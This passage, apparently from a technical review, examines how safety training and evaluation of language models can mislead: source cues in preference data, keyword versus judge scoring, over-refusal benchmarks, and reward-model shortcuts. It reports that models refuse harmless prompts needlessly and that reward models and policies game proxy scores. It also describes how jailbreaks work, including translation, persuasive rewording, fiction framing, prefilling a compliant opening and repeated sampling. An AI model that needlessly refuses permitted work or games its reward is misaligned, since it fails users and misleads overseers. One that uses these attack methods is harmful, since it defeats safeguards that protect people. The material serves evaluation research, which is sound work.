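| Safety tests | 100 direct harmful requests | Refusal and jailbreak tests |

The choice of test can't explain why Wang and colleagues' results were worse. After training on the Qwen 3B pairs, Geng and colleagues' model still scored 96.2 on HarmBench, while Wang and colleagues' source-labelled models complied with about half of the direct requests on average. Jailbreaks would probably have made Wang and colleagues' results even worse.

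The rejected answers are a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues' source-labelled pairs trained each model against its own refusals, whereas Geng and colleagues took the rejected refusals from another model, which put less direct pressure on the student's own refusals. Wang and colleagues' safest recipe also used the model's own answers as the rejected ones, so doing this isn't harmful in itself. But in that recipe the model also wrote the chosen answers, so its refusals could be either chosen or rejected.

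The starting model and the prompts probably also matter. Tülu-3-8B-SFT already refused almost all unsafe requests, and most of its preference training concerned subjects other than safety. A label assigned without considering harm can still correctly identify the better answer to an algebra question, but it is more likely to be reversed or meaningless when the request is harmful. All of Wang and colleagues' prompts came from a safety dataset.

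The labels didn't track harm in either study, and taking the chosen responses from a safer model didn't guarantee a safer student. Wang and colleagues' models were unsafe after training on GPT-4o's answers, and Geng and colleagues' student became easier to jailbreak despite Llama 3B's advantage over Llama 1B. What the individual pairs teach about harm seems to matter more than which generator is safer on average.

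The findings are therefore compatible. Source labels can improve general ability because the stronger model usually writes the better answer. They are much less reliable for safety because a stronger model isn't always safer and many pairs may not differ in harm. This explanation fits the published results, but no study has varied these conditions one at a time.

### An experiment to separate the causes

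A researcher could test the explanation by training copies of one model on the same harmful and harmless prompts, with five kinds of pair. A and B are outside models of similar ability.

| Data | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers | The trained model's | The trained model's | People judge harm |
| One outside model | A's | A's | People judge harm |
| Balanced mixture | A's in half the pairs, B's in half | The other model's | People judge harm |
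| Fixed winner, checked | A's | B's | People confirm that A's is better |
| Fixed winner, unchecked | A's | B's | Source alone |

On harmless prompts, people would judge helpfulness instead, so that needless refusals didn't win.

Comparing training on the model's own answers with training on A's answers would measure the effect of off-policy data. Comparing training on A's answers with training on the balanced mixture would show whether mixing sources is harmful when source doesn't predict the label. If training on the checked pairs with a fixed winner produced a less safe model than the balanced mixture did, the source cue would be the likely cause, because people had confirmed the labels in both. Any further loss of safety with unchecked pairs would come from invalid labels.

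A sixth dataset would test whether putting a model's own answers only on the rejected side is especially harmful. In every pair, A's answer would be chosen over the trained model's own, and every label would be checked.

The comparison would be fair only if the first four datasets had the same number of pairs and similar differences in harm between the two answers. Otherwise, a dataset might do better because its pairs were clearer. The researcher would also need to measure safety before DPO and repeat each run with several random seeds. With attack success rates near 25% and about 600 harmful requests per model, a 5-point difference would equal two standard errors. Testing harmless requests too would show whether a safer model had learned to recognise harm or just to refuse more often.

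## Telling harmlessness from the appearance of it

A refusal is easier to recognise than harm, so safety scores often depend on how an answer is worded. Wang and colleagues scored their trained models' answers in two ways, and the results could differ widely. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had an attack success rate of 89% by one measure and 3% by the other after training on the six-model peer pool, compared with 14% and 4% after training on the full pool of eleven models.

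### Keywords and judges

The higher figure in each pair comes from a keyword search, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The lower figure is the share of answers that GPT-4o rated 5 on a harm scale of 1 to 5.

The average score helps explain the 86-point gap. The Mistral model trained on the peer pool averaged 1.15 over 100 answers, for a total of 15 points above the minimum. Three 5s account for 12 of those points, so at most three other answers scored above 1. At least 83 answers therefore contained no listed refusal phrase and still got the lowest harm score. These answers could be refusals in unusual words, incoherent text or off-topic replies, and neither count distinguishes between them.

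The choice of count also changes which training data looks safest. These are averages over the six models:

| Recipe | Attack success by keywords | Attack success by judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred chosen | 85.7% | 56.5% |
| Larger model chosen | 85.0% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o chosen | 77.3% | 53.8% |
| Human-labelled | 73.7% | 25.7% |
| Peer pool | 63.2% | 28.3% |
| Self-generated | 54.2% | 14.3% |
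| Full pool | 36.3% | 22.2% |

Self-generated pairs were the safest for every model by the judge's count, but the full pool was the safest for five models and tied for first on the sixth when safety was measured by keywords.

GPT-4o's style may explain the difference, because its answers were in the full pool but not in the other ranked datasets. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reports that nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals took the form "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." In Wang and colleagues' published example, the Llama-2-7B trained on the full pool begins "Sorry, but I can't complete this task", while the version trained on its own answers calls the request inappropriate for the platform. If models learned GPT-4o's stock refusal from the full pool, their keyword scores would improve even if they became no less harmful. This is an inference from one example and a pattern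 in an earlier GPT-4 model.

Keyword searches can err in either direction. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of attack on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the answers back. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by keywords but only 2.7% when measured by a Qwen3-30B judge that also considered how specific and convincing each answer was. Of the 50 answers from Vicuna-7B that the researchers reviewed, 31 just translated the request back into English.

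The opposite error appeared when they reworded the requests persuasively. On Vicuna, the keyword search counted 46 of the 50 requests as successful attacks, whereas the judge counted all 50. For the other four requests, every answer contained a refusal phrase, but the judge rated at least one answer to each as useful.

A judge's verdict depends on its instructions. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o that a model should avoid giving both "affirmative responses" and helpful information when a request is prohibited. That may be why answers that agreed to a request for an exploit script scored 5 even though they contained no code.

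### Four measurements

Before calling a model harmless, a developer needs to know how often it answers harmful requests with harmful content, and how often it refuses harmless requests that look harmful. The developer also needs to know whether rewording a request or adapting an attack makes the model more harmful, and how useful its harmful answers would be to someone who wanted them.

The scores below are invented. One policy refuses only when it should, one refuses everything, and one apologizes and then complies when a request is harmful.

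| Measurement | Harmless | Refuses everything | Apologises, then complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success by keywords | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| Harmful content, direct requests | 2% | 0% | 80% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| Harmful content, adaptive attacks | 7% | 0% | 90% |
| Average usefulness to an attacker (0 to 1) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.65 |

The keyword search gives all three policies nearly the same score. Checking responses for harmful content identifies the policy that apologises and then complies, but it rates the policy that refuses everything as slightly safer than the harmless one. Only tests on harmless requests can detect that the policy refuses too much.

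The last two rows would identify other kinds of model, though they don't separate these policies any further. One such model might refuse direct requests but comply when someone rewords them. Another might agree to every request but write nothing an attacker could use.

### Harmful content over repeated attempts

The usual attack success rate is the share of requests for which a judge finds at least one harmful answer. It therefore depends on how many answers the model gives. If each answer to a request has an independent probability $p$ of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful answer in $K$ attempts is

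$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p = 1\%$, this rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90 attempts, although the model hasn't changed.

Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat each of their 50 requests 100 times, without a jailbreak and at an ordinary randomness setting. The keyword search found at least one apparent success for every request, and the Qwen judge found at least one for 50% of them. The researchers read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%. With only one answer per request, both automated methods had found no successes.

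If every request had the same chance of getting a harmful answer, a 50% success rate after 100 attempts would mean about 0.7% per attempt. A test with one answer to each of 50 requests would then find no harmful answers about 70% of the time. Real requests differ in this chance, so the calculation is only illustrative, but it shows how a model can pass a small test and still fail in regular use. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) calls a failure hidden if it is absent from the first five answers but appears by the 25th.

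The number of attempts allowed can also change which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna, an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story succeeded 32% of the time with one answer per request, while repeated rewording succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five answers, the story succeeded 66% of the time and rewording 16%. They also cut the number of separate rewording searches from five to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

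### Refusing harmless requests

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. Röttger and colleagues labelled each answer by hand as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. A partial refusal might say that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then suggest ways to do it. Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Any direct attempt to answer counts as full compliance, even if it is inaccurate, so a good score doesn't mean the answers are helpful.

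Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*, by using a language model to turn toxic requests into harmless ones that still look suspicious. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The test contains 600 toxic prompts and 80,000 harmless prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several strong models had refused. A keyword search scores responses to the full set, and GPT-4 scores responses to the hard and toxic prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a classifier with OR-Bench's labels of direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal, and counts both kinds of refusal towards the over-refusal rate.

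Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89. Most of the models that looked safer therefore also refused more harmless prompts.

XSTest is now almost too easy for newer models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026. They refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts and between 6.2% and 32.8% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. Jordan counted blocks by the providers' safety filters separately, so users may have been turned away more often than these figures show.

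A low refusal rate on general prompts can also hide a problem in a specialised field. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 97.2% of 180 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80.6%. Sixty of those trials used benign prompts, and Opus refused in 91.7% of them and Sonnet in 41.7%. The counts imply that both models refused in all of the other 120 trials, so Opus's higher overall rate came entirely from benign prompts and is not evidence that it was safer.

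### Usefulness to an attacker

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote and collected 313 harmful requests that have specific, checkable answers. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With $r = 1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and with $s$ and $c$ for the two ratings, the score is

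$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

Nguyen and colleagues' Qwen judge gave a score of 0 to refusals and to incoherent answers with the lowest rating for both qualities. A middling answer, rated 3 on both, scored 0.5. They counted an attack as successful only if it scored above 0.5, while *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* treats any score above 0 as a failure. A middling answer is therefore a failure under that paper's threshold but not a successful attack under Nguyen and colleagues'.

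Souly and colleagues checked several scoring methods against human ratings of 1,361 answers. Five people rated the answers, and the researchers rescaled the median rating to between 0 and 1. The last column compares how people and each scoring method ranked different attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Scoring method | Average error against people | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | +0.484 | −0.39 |
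| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.85 |

The keyword search greatly overstated harm and tended to rank weaker attacks above stronger ones. GPT-4 Judge also overstated harm, and the scoring rules that Wang and colleagues used derive from it. Their rules differ in wording, judge model and strict threshold, so the size of the error in their scores is unknown.

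The effectiveness of jailbreaks is often overstated, partly because many jailbreaks make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that complies with harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

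A low StrongREJECT score can mean that the model refuses to help or that it can't. A 7-billion-parameter model that can't write a working exploit gets a low score even if it never refuses, and a stronger model trained on the same preference pairs might score much higher. Testing the model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty would help to distinguish the two explanations. The score can also be misleading because any response judged to be a refusal gets zero. If a judge treats an opening apology as a refusal, the score is zero whatever follows, and AI judges are known to favour apologies.

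### Safety in the first few words

A model can refuse direct requests reliably even if training has changed little more than how its answers begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) drew attention to this problem, often called shallow alignment. An answer that begins "I cannot" naturally continues as a refusal, so training can produce refusals just by making that opening likely, while barely changing what the model would write after a different one. If an attacker supplies the first words of a compliant answer, the model may continue it.

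Preference training could easily affect mainly the opening words of an answer. When chosen answers begin with a refusal and rejected ones don't, the opening words are enough to tell them apart, and the DPO loss can become small before the model learns much about the rest of the answer. This is an inference from the loss, but the prefilling attack tests it directly by forcing a harmful opening. The attack succeeded much less often after Kumar and colleagues' staged training than after standard DPO, so a different training method can extend safety further into an answer.

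Later work has looked inside models for an explanation. Jordan cites experiments in which a single direction in a model's internal activity controlled refusal separately from the model's representation of harm. A model might therefore stop refusing a request while still representing it as harmful. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, is more cautious. It treats the idea that safety training changes a model's output more than its underlying representations as a hypothesis tied to the models and interventions tested.

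Shallow alignment could also explain why asking the same question repeatedly eventually gets a harmful answer, because random sampling sometimes produces an opening that isn't a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may only make harmful answers unlikely. They leave open whether some of the extra successes are incoherent answers that the judge mistakenly counted as harmful.

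### A defender tested with adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack changes in response to the target model. In PAIR and TAP, another language model keeps rewording a request based on the target's replies. GCG uses the target's weights to find text that makes the target comply. Fixed attack prompts take less compute to run, but they were usually developed against other models.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of test to AdvGame, which trains an attacker and a defender together. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request while keeping its meaning, and the defender answers it. A judge compares pairs of answers. If the request is harmful, it picks the one that better steers the user towards safe information, and if the request is harmless, it picks the more helpful one. The attacker earns reward when the defender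 treats a harmful request as harmless, or the reverse. Paulus and colleagues did not reward the attacker for every bad answer, because it could then earn reward by getting the defender to write gibberish.

AdvGame uses separate models as attacker and defender, while the competing method, Self-RedTeam (2025), uses self-play, in which one model takes both roles. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is bound to be unsafe as a defender.

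| Model and training | Fixed HarmBench attacks | PAIR | TAP | GCG | WildJailbreak: harmless answered | XSTest: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 31.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 100.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 4.7% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 25.0% | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 98.8% | 84.4% |
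| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 7.4% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% |

The first four columns of percentages are attack success rates, where lower is better. Self-RedTeam cut Qwen's rate by almost half on fixed attacks but by only about a sixth against PAIR, so testing only on fixed attacks would have overstated the improvement. AdvGame did far better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR and TAP. It did no better against GCG on Qwen, probably because its attacker writes readable prompts and GCG's added text is usually gibberish. Adaptive tests are more informative when they include attacks unlike those used in training.

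The two tests of over-refusal gave opposite results for AdvGame's Llama model. It answered more of XSTest's harmless prompts than the original model did, but far fewer of WildJailbreak's, which imitate the style of jailbreaks. Training against disguised attacks seems to have made the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, and XSTest alone would not have shown this.

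### Choosing the judge

The judge that evaluates the trained model should be unrelated to the models that wrote or labelled its training data. Otherwise preference leakage can raise the score, and the judge may miss mistakes that the policy learned from a similar labeller.

Paulus and colleagues give an example of how a training judge's rewards can be misleading. In one version of AdvGame, the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them. Training rewards looked better for both attacker and defender in this version, but they were not comparable across versions because each version's own judge produced them. GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training rewards, evaluated the Qwen defenders. Attack success on HarmBench was 14.1% after training with separate scores and 4.7% after training with comparisons.

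Other studies use the same model to generate text and to judge it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o was both a generator and the judge, and Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-30B both to write persuasive prompts and to score the answers to them. The Qwen judge gave this persuasive attack a success rate of 52.7%, the highest of the eight attacks, while a separately trained classifier gave it 6.7%. The Qwen judge may still be more accurate, since the classifier also gave the science-fiction attack zero on every model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a separate final judge where possible and disclosing the overlap where it isn't.

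An unrelated judge can still be wrong, so people need to check a sample of its verdicts. The sample should include translated answers, incoherent text and refusals that go on to give harmful content, since scoring methods disagree most on these. Ulurmak and Kurban found no safety test with several measurements that developers apply consistently to leading models. Developers differ in the judges they use, the attacks they allow and the number of attempts, so published attack success rates are comparable only if all three match.

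## Detecting shortcuts in the data and reward model before training

Source cues are present in the preference pairs before policy training, so a developer can look for them while the data is still easy to change. Some checks need only the pairs, and others need a reward model, which RLHF requires anyway. DPO has no separate reward model, but a developer can train a small one on the same pairs to test. The developer can then only infer whether the policy would learn the same shortcut.

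### Baselines that should fail

The simplest check tries to predict the labels from the generators' names. It gives each generator a single strength $s$ and fits

$$P(\text{A's answer is chosen over B's}) = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

One check fits a classifier to predict each pair's label from the two generators' names, without any text, and measures its accuracy on held-out pairs. If the same generator wrote both answers in every pair, the accuracy is 50%. If generator A wins 80% of its pairs against generator B, the accuracy is about 80%. If a fixed rule always prefers one generator's answer, as in orca_dpo_pairs, it is 100%.

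Accuracy may be high because A's answers are safer. To find out, the developer can have people judge the harm in a sample of pairs, then repeat the calculation on pairs whose answers are equally harmless. If A still wins 80% of those, differences in harm cannot be the reason. The check also doesn't test whether the text reveals which model wrote it, so a second classifier should try to guess the generator from the answer. This is often easy. Li and colleagues' BERT classifier could usually tell which of three large models a student model had learned from.

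Another baseline predicts the label from the answers without the prompt, so it can use only signals that don't depend on the prompt. *RRM* (2024) calls these "context-free artifacts" and argues that ordinary reward training cannot separate them from contextual signals. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating an artifact as independent of both the prompt and the intention behind it. The linear classifier in *More is Less* is a related check that measured how easily chosen answers can be told from rejected ones.

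The distinction is less clear for safety than for helpfulness. Whether "I can't help with that" is a good answer depends on the prompt, but working instructions for a weapon are harmful whatever the prompt, so an answer-only classifier should beat 50% even on perfect safety data. A fairer test uses only pairs where both answers are refusals or where people found both equally harmless. If the classifier still predicts the label well, it must be using something other than harm.

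High accuracy from either baseline shows that a cue is available, but the reward model may not use it. A weak cue can also matter more than its accuracy suggests. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which the longer answer was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets. A baseline that always picked the longer answer would be right only that often, so length would look nearly harmless, yet reward models trained on such data developed a strong correlation between length and score.

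Low accuracy isn't a guarantee either, because a reward model can favour a generator for reasons unrelated to the labels. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares how several reward models score the same set of answers, so differences in the answers' quality affect every reward model alike. Reward models favoured answers from the language model they were built on, or from its family, slightly more than other reward models did. Reward models trained on Tulu preference data also favoured Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on Skywork's data did.

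### Holding out a generator

Suppose five generators wrote a dataset. The developer trains one reward model on pairs from four of them and a second on the same number of pairs from all five. Both reward models then rank new pairs in which the fifth generator wrote both answers and people judged which was less harmful. The developer measures the difference in accuracy between the two reward models.

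Both answers in these pairs come from the same generator, so recognising the generator doesn't help to choose between them. The toy reward $(1, 0)$, which scores only style, would do no better than guessing here, although it could be right on every ordinary validation pair from a dataset where one generator's answer is always preferred.

The second reward model is needed because some generators' answers are harder to rank than others', and without a comparison a developer could mistake harder pairs for a failure to generalise. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) splits results by the model that wrote the answers. Six reward models all scored higher on answers by Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B than on answers by GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 0.639 on Gemma's answers and 0.578 on Claude's. The tests covered knowledge, mathematics, coding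 and following instructions, and used existing reward models instead of training new ones with a generator left out.

Holding out a whole family of related generators is safer than holding out just one. A model trained on GPT-4o's output may write much like GPT-4o, so holding out one while training the reward model on the other's data would make the test too easy.

Passing this test shows that the reward model has learned something about harm, but not that it ignores style. The toy weights $(1.4, 2.2)$ rank every pair by a single author just as well as $(0, 2.2)$ do. Their rankings can differ only when the two answers have different authors.

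### Four scores for style and harm

Measuring both effects takes four answers to the same harmful request: a harmless and a harmful answer in A's style, and a harmless and a harmful answer in B's. The reward model scores all four, and the developer averages the scores over many requests. These scores are invented:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Style A | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Style B | 0.5 | −0.3 |

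The harmless answer scores 0.8 higher than the harmful one in both styles (the harm effect), and style A scores 2.5 higher than the other style at both levels of harm (the style effect). If the harm effect had differed between the styles, it would mean that the reward model can distinguish harmful from harmless answers better in one generator's writing than in the other's.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps between the scores give these probabilities:

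| Harmless answer | Harmful answer | Gap | Probability that the harmless answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | Style B | 3.3 | 96% |
| Style A | Style A | 0.8 | 69% |
| Style B | Style B | 0.8 | 69% |
| Style B | Style A | −1.7 | 15% |

If A wrote every chosen answer in the validation set and B wrote every rejected one, the reward model would rank every pair correctly, even though it prefers a harmful answer in A's style to a harmless one in B's. If 5% of the validation pairs presented that choice, it would still be 95% accurate. A policy trained against this reward would gain about three times as much from adopting A's style as from making a harmful answer harmless.

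Averages can hide mistakes on individual requests, so the developer should also count how often the harmless answer wins in each kind of pair. The four cells are hard to fill because a model with strong safety training rarely writes the harmful answers. The developer could instruct each generator to refuse or comply, as Han and colleagues did for WildGuardMix, or have another model rewrite a harmful answer in A's style. The rewriting model may add its own style, and with either method people have to check that the answers differ in harm.

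The benchmark *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger version of this design. It includes a good and a bad answer to each prompt, each written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every good version with every bad one gives nine comparisons. The "Easy" score covers the three in which the good answer has the richer style, "Normal" the three with matching styles, and "Hard" the three in which the bad answer has the richer style.

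One of their examples shows how little content can affect the score. A reward model gave a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, more than the correct one.

Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o write both answers for most of their benchmark, because a reward model could otherwise pass by recognising the stronger model's style. But for the 284 genuinely harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the harmful answers, so a reward model could do well by preferring GPT-4o's writing. The short and plain versions of these answers may carry less of this cue, since GPT-4o rewrote both answers to produce them.

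### Tracing a bias to training pairs

On *RM-Bench*, a reward model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained from Gemma 2 9B was right 87.6% of the time on the Easy comparisons and 42.4% on the Hard ones. They then looked for the training pairs responsible. Their method, patterning, estimates how the loss $\phi$ on part of the benchmark would change if one training pair had more weight. This quantity is the pair's susceptibility:

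$$\chi_{\text{pair}} = -\,\text{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_{\text{pair}} - L\big]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{pair}}$ is the loss on that pair and $L$ is the average training loss. The covariance is computed over many slightly altered copies of the reward model. If copies that fit a pair unusually well tend to do badly on the Hard comparisons, $\chi_{\text{pair}}$ is positive, and more weight on that pair would increase the Hard loss.

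The researchers used these values to reweight every pair and retrain the reward model. Accuracy on the Hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% and overall accuracy barely changed. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also worked for Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that the weights reflect the data and not just one reward model.

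As a side effect, the repair made the reward model more inclined to prefer needless refusals. Its accuracy collapsed on harmless prompts that look alarming, where the right choice is a helpful answer over a refusal. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used the weights to identify a small class of training pairs as the main cause, and confirmed this with an ablation. A second version, which set separate targets for each subject area, raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and overall accuracy by 1.7, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

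Patterning needs a benchmark that already measures the bias, so it cannot discover unknown biases. The pairs with a harmless answer in B's style and a harmful one in A's could in principle serve as the benchmark for a source cue, but this extension is untested.

### Changing one trait at a time

A counterfactual pair contains two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one trait. The inputs are a set of answers, a trait to test and a reward model, and the output is how often the reward model prefers the version with more of the trait. Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose results on jargon and lists appeared earlier, tested five traits:

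| Trait | What the altered answer does |
|---|---|
| Length | Makes the same points in more words |
| Structure | Turns prose into a list |
| Jargon | Uses needless technical terms |
| Sycophancy | Flatters or agrees with the user |
| Vagueness | Makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones |

In one study, a language model rewrote each answer to add a trait, then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared these two rewrites with each other, so both versions contained the rewriting model's style. If it had used the original answer instead, that style would have been a source cue in the test.

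For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with the trait, and the miscalibration rate is the share in which it disagrees with the majority of the three people. Both measures are needed because the skew alone doesn't show whether the model agrees with people. The reward models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so the miscalibration rate was only about 15%. The reward models preferred sycophantic versions about as often as people did, but disagreed with the majority on about 40% of pairs because the models and people preferred sycophancy in different pairs.

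The 39.4% average disagreement given earlier is the miscalibration rate across all five traits. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a trait and the preferred answer was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models, so the models tended to reward traits that people mildly disliked.

The repair described earlier, which added training pairs, lowered miscalibration by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Miscalibration rose by 4.7 points for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy, traits that the reward models had not favoured more than people did. A developer should therefore compare the skew with people's preferences before repairing it.

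*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test while the reward model is still training. It alters answers without changing their meaning, measures how much the margin moves and whether the preference flips, and gives less weight to pairs that are sensitive to the change. This should work best when only some pairs contain the shortcut. If one generator wrote every chosen answer, nearly every pair would be sensitive to style, and lowering all their weights would still train the reward model to favor that generator's style.

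Counterfactual pairs reveal only the shortcuts that someone thought to test for. To look for cues to which model wrote an answer, a developer could rewrite one model's answers in another's style while keeping their content. This changes many traits at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues used general questions and filtered out offensive ones, so their results provide little evidence about refusals or harmful answers.

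### Preference instability

A reward model can also reverse its ranking of a pair when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls this preference instability. The researchers started with 2,312 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH data and kept, for each reward model, the pairs it ranked correctly. In one test they paraphrased both answers. In another they left the advice unchanged but added a sentence to the better answer warning that it might be unsafe, and a sentence to the worse one saying it was safe.

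| Reward model | Correct at first | Flipped by added safety sentences | Flipped by paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 36.0% | 41.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 4B | 63.8% | 33.1% | 37.8% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 76.0% | 53.2% |

The last two columns are shares of the pairs that the model ranked correctly at first. The researchers tried up to five versions of the added sentences on each pair and counted a flip if any of them worked, so a single version would flip fewer. Beaver-7B was the least stable despite its safety training. Its initial rankings were barely better than chance, so many of the correct ones may have had small margins.

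To detect flipped pairs, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained a classifier on the differences between the two answers' features. For the Llama-based reward model, this classifier distinguished flipped pairs from unaltered ones with 93.9% accuracy when the change was an added safety sentence and 94.6% when it was a paraphrase. A classifier that used the raw internal activity scored 68.9% and 50.9%.

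The detector's accuracy came partly from recognising how the researchers had built the examples. Accuracy fell to 83.1% on safety sentences with new wording. GPT-4o had written the paraphrases used in training, and when Claude wrote new ones, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. The detector had apparently learned some of GPT-4o's style, a source cue of the unreliable kind it was meant to find.

The same features can help repair a reward model without retraining it. A small added network that adjusts the score restored the correct order in 81.3% of the pairs flipped by safety sentences, but only 20.5% of those flipped by paraphrase. Like the detector, this network has to learn from examples of the failure. If a reward model consistently prefers one generator, rewording may never flip the ranking, so the test would count that preference as stable.

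### Evaluator stress tests

An evaluator stress test applies the same principle to anything that assigns a score. It changes an output in ways that should not affect the score, checks that the meaning is unchanged, and measures whether the score moves. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes this test for both reinforcement learning and language models.

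That title and method date from a January 2026 revision. The first version, from July 2025, was called *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* and contained no language model experiments. It tested six other detectors on agents in Atari games, simulated robots and similar environments. On 2,156 episodes labeled by experts, 78.4% of the episodes the detectors flagged involved reward hacking (precision), and the detectors caught 81.7% of the episodes that did (recall).

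The revision reports the same two figures for the stress test. It is unclear why a different method would produce identical results, so the figures are weak evidence for the stress test. They also come from reinforcement learning environments, so applying them to a safety reward model would be an inference. Like counterfactual pairs, the stress test finds sensitivity only to the changes someone chose to make.

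### Use on multi-model safety data

*More is Less* applied its linear classifier to safety pairs written by several models. It also tested length, formatting and relevance by retraining on altered pairs. *RM-Bench* includes safety answers from two models, but it varies the answers' length and formatting, not which model wrote them.

Two studies, one by Bharadwaj and colleagues and one by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, examined reward models trained on Skywork's preference data. That data includes data from WildGuard, where eight models wrote the answers. Neither study compared results across the models that wrote the answers, so a cue to which model wrote an answer could have been present without affecting any reported number. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* did not make this comparison either, and the harmlessness data it used came from a single model in the original collection.

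The identity-only baseline, the held-out generator and the four-cell test with generators as the styles have no known results on multi-model safety data. The pairs from *More is Less* would be a natural starting point. The identity-only baseline would score 100% by construction on the paper's three source-labelled recipes. Its score on the two ranked pools would be more informative, because a reward model picked the winners there and nobody has reported how often each generator won.

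## Detecting exploitation during and after training

Checks on the data and the reward model can miss a shortcut that becomes visible only when a policy starts to exploit it. The basic warning sign during training is that the score being optimised keeps rising while an independent measure of harmlessness stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves have this shape, with their gold reward model as the independent measure. The same sign can appear with DPO. When Wang and colleagues trained models to prefer GPT-4o's answers, the loss fell almost to zero, but attacks still succeeded about half the time.

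### The gap between the two scores

To look for this gap, a developer saves copies of the policy during training, has each copy answer the same prompts, and plots the average trained score beside the independent measure. Reward scores have no fixed zero, so the developer compares how far each measure has moved since training began. The independent measure could be the four safety measurements described earlier, scored by a judge that was not used in training.

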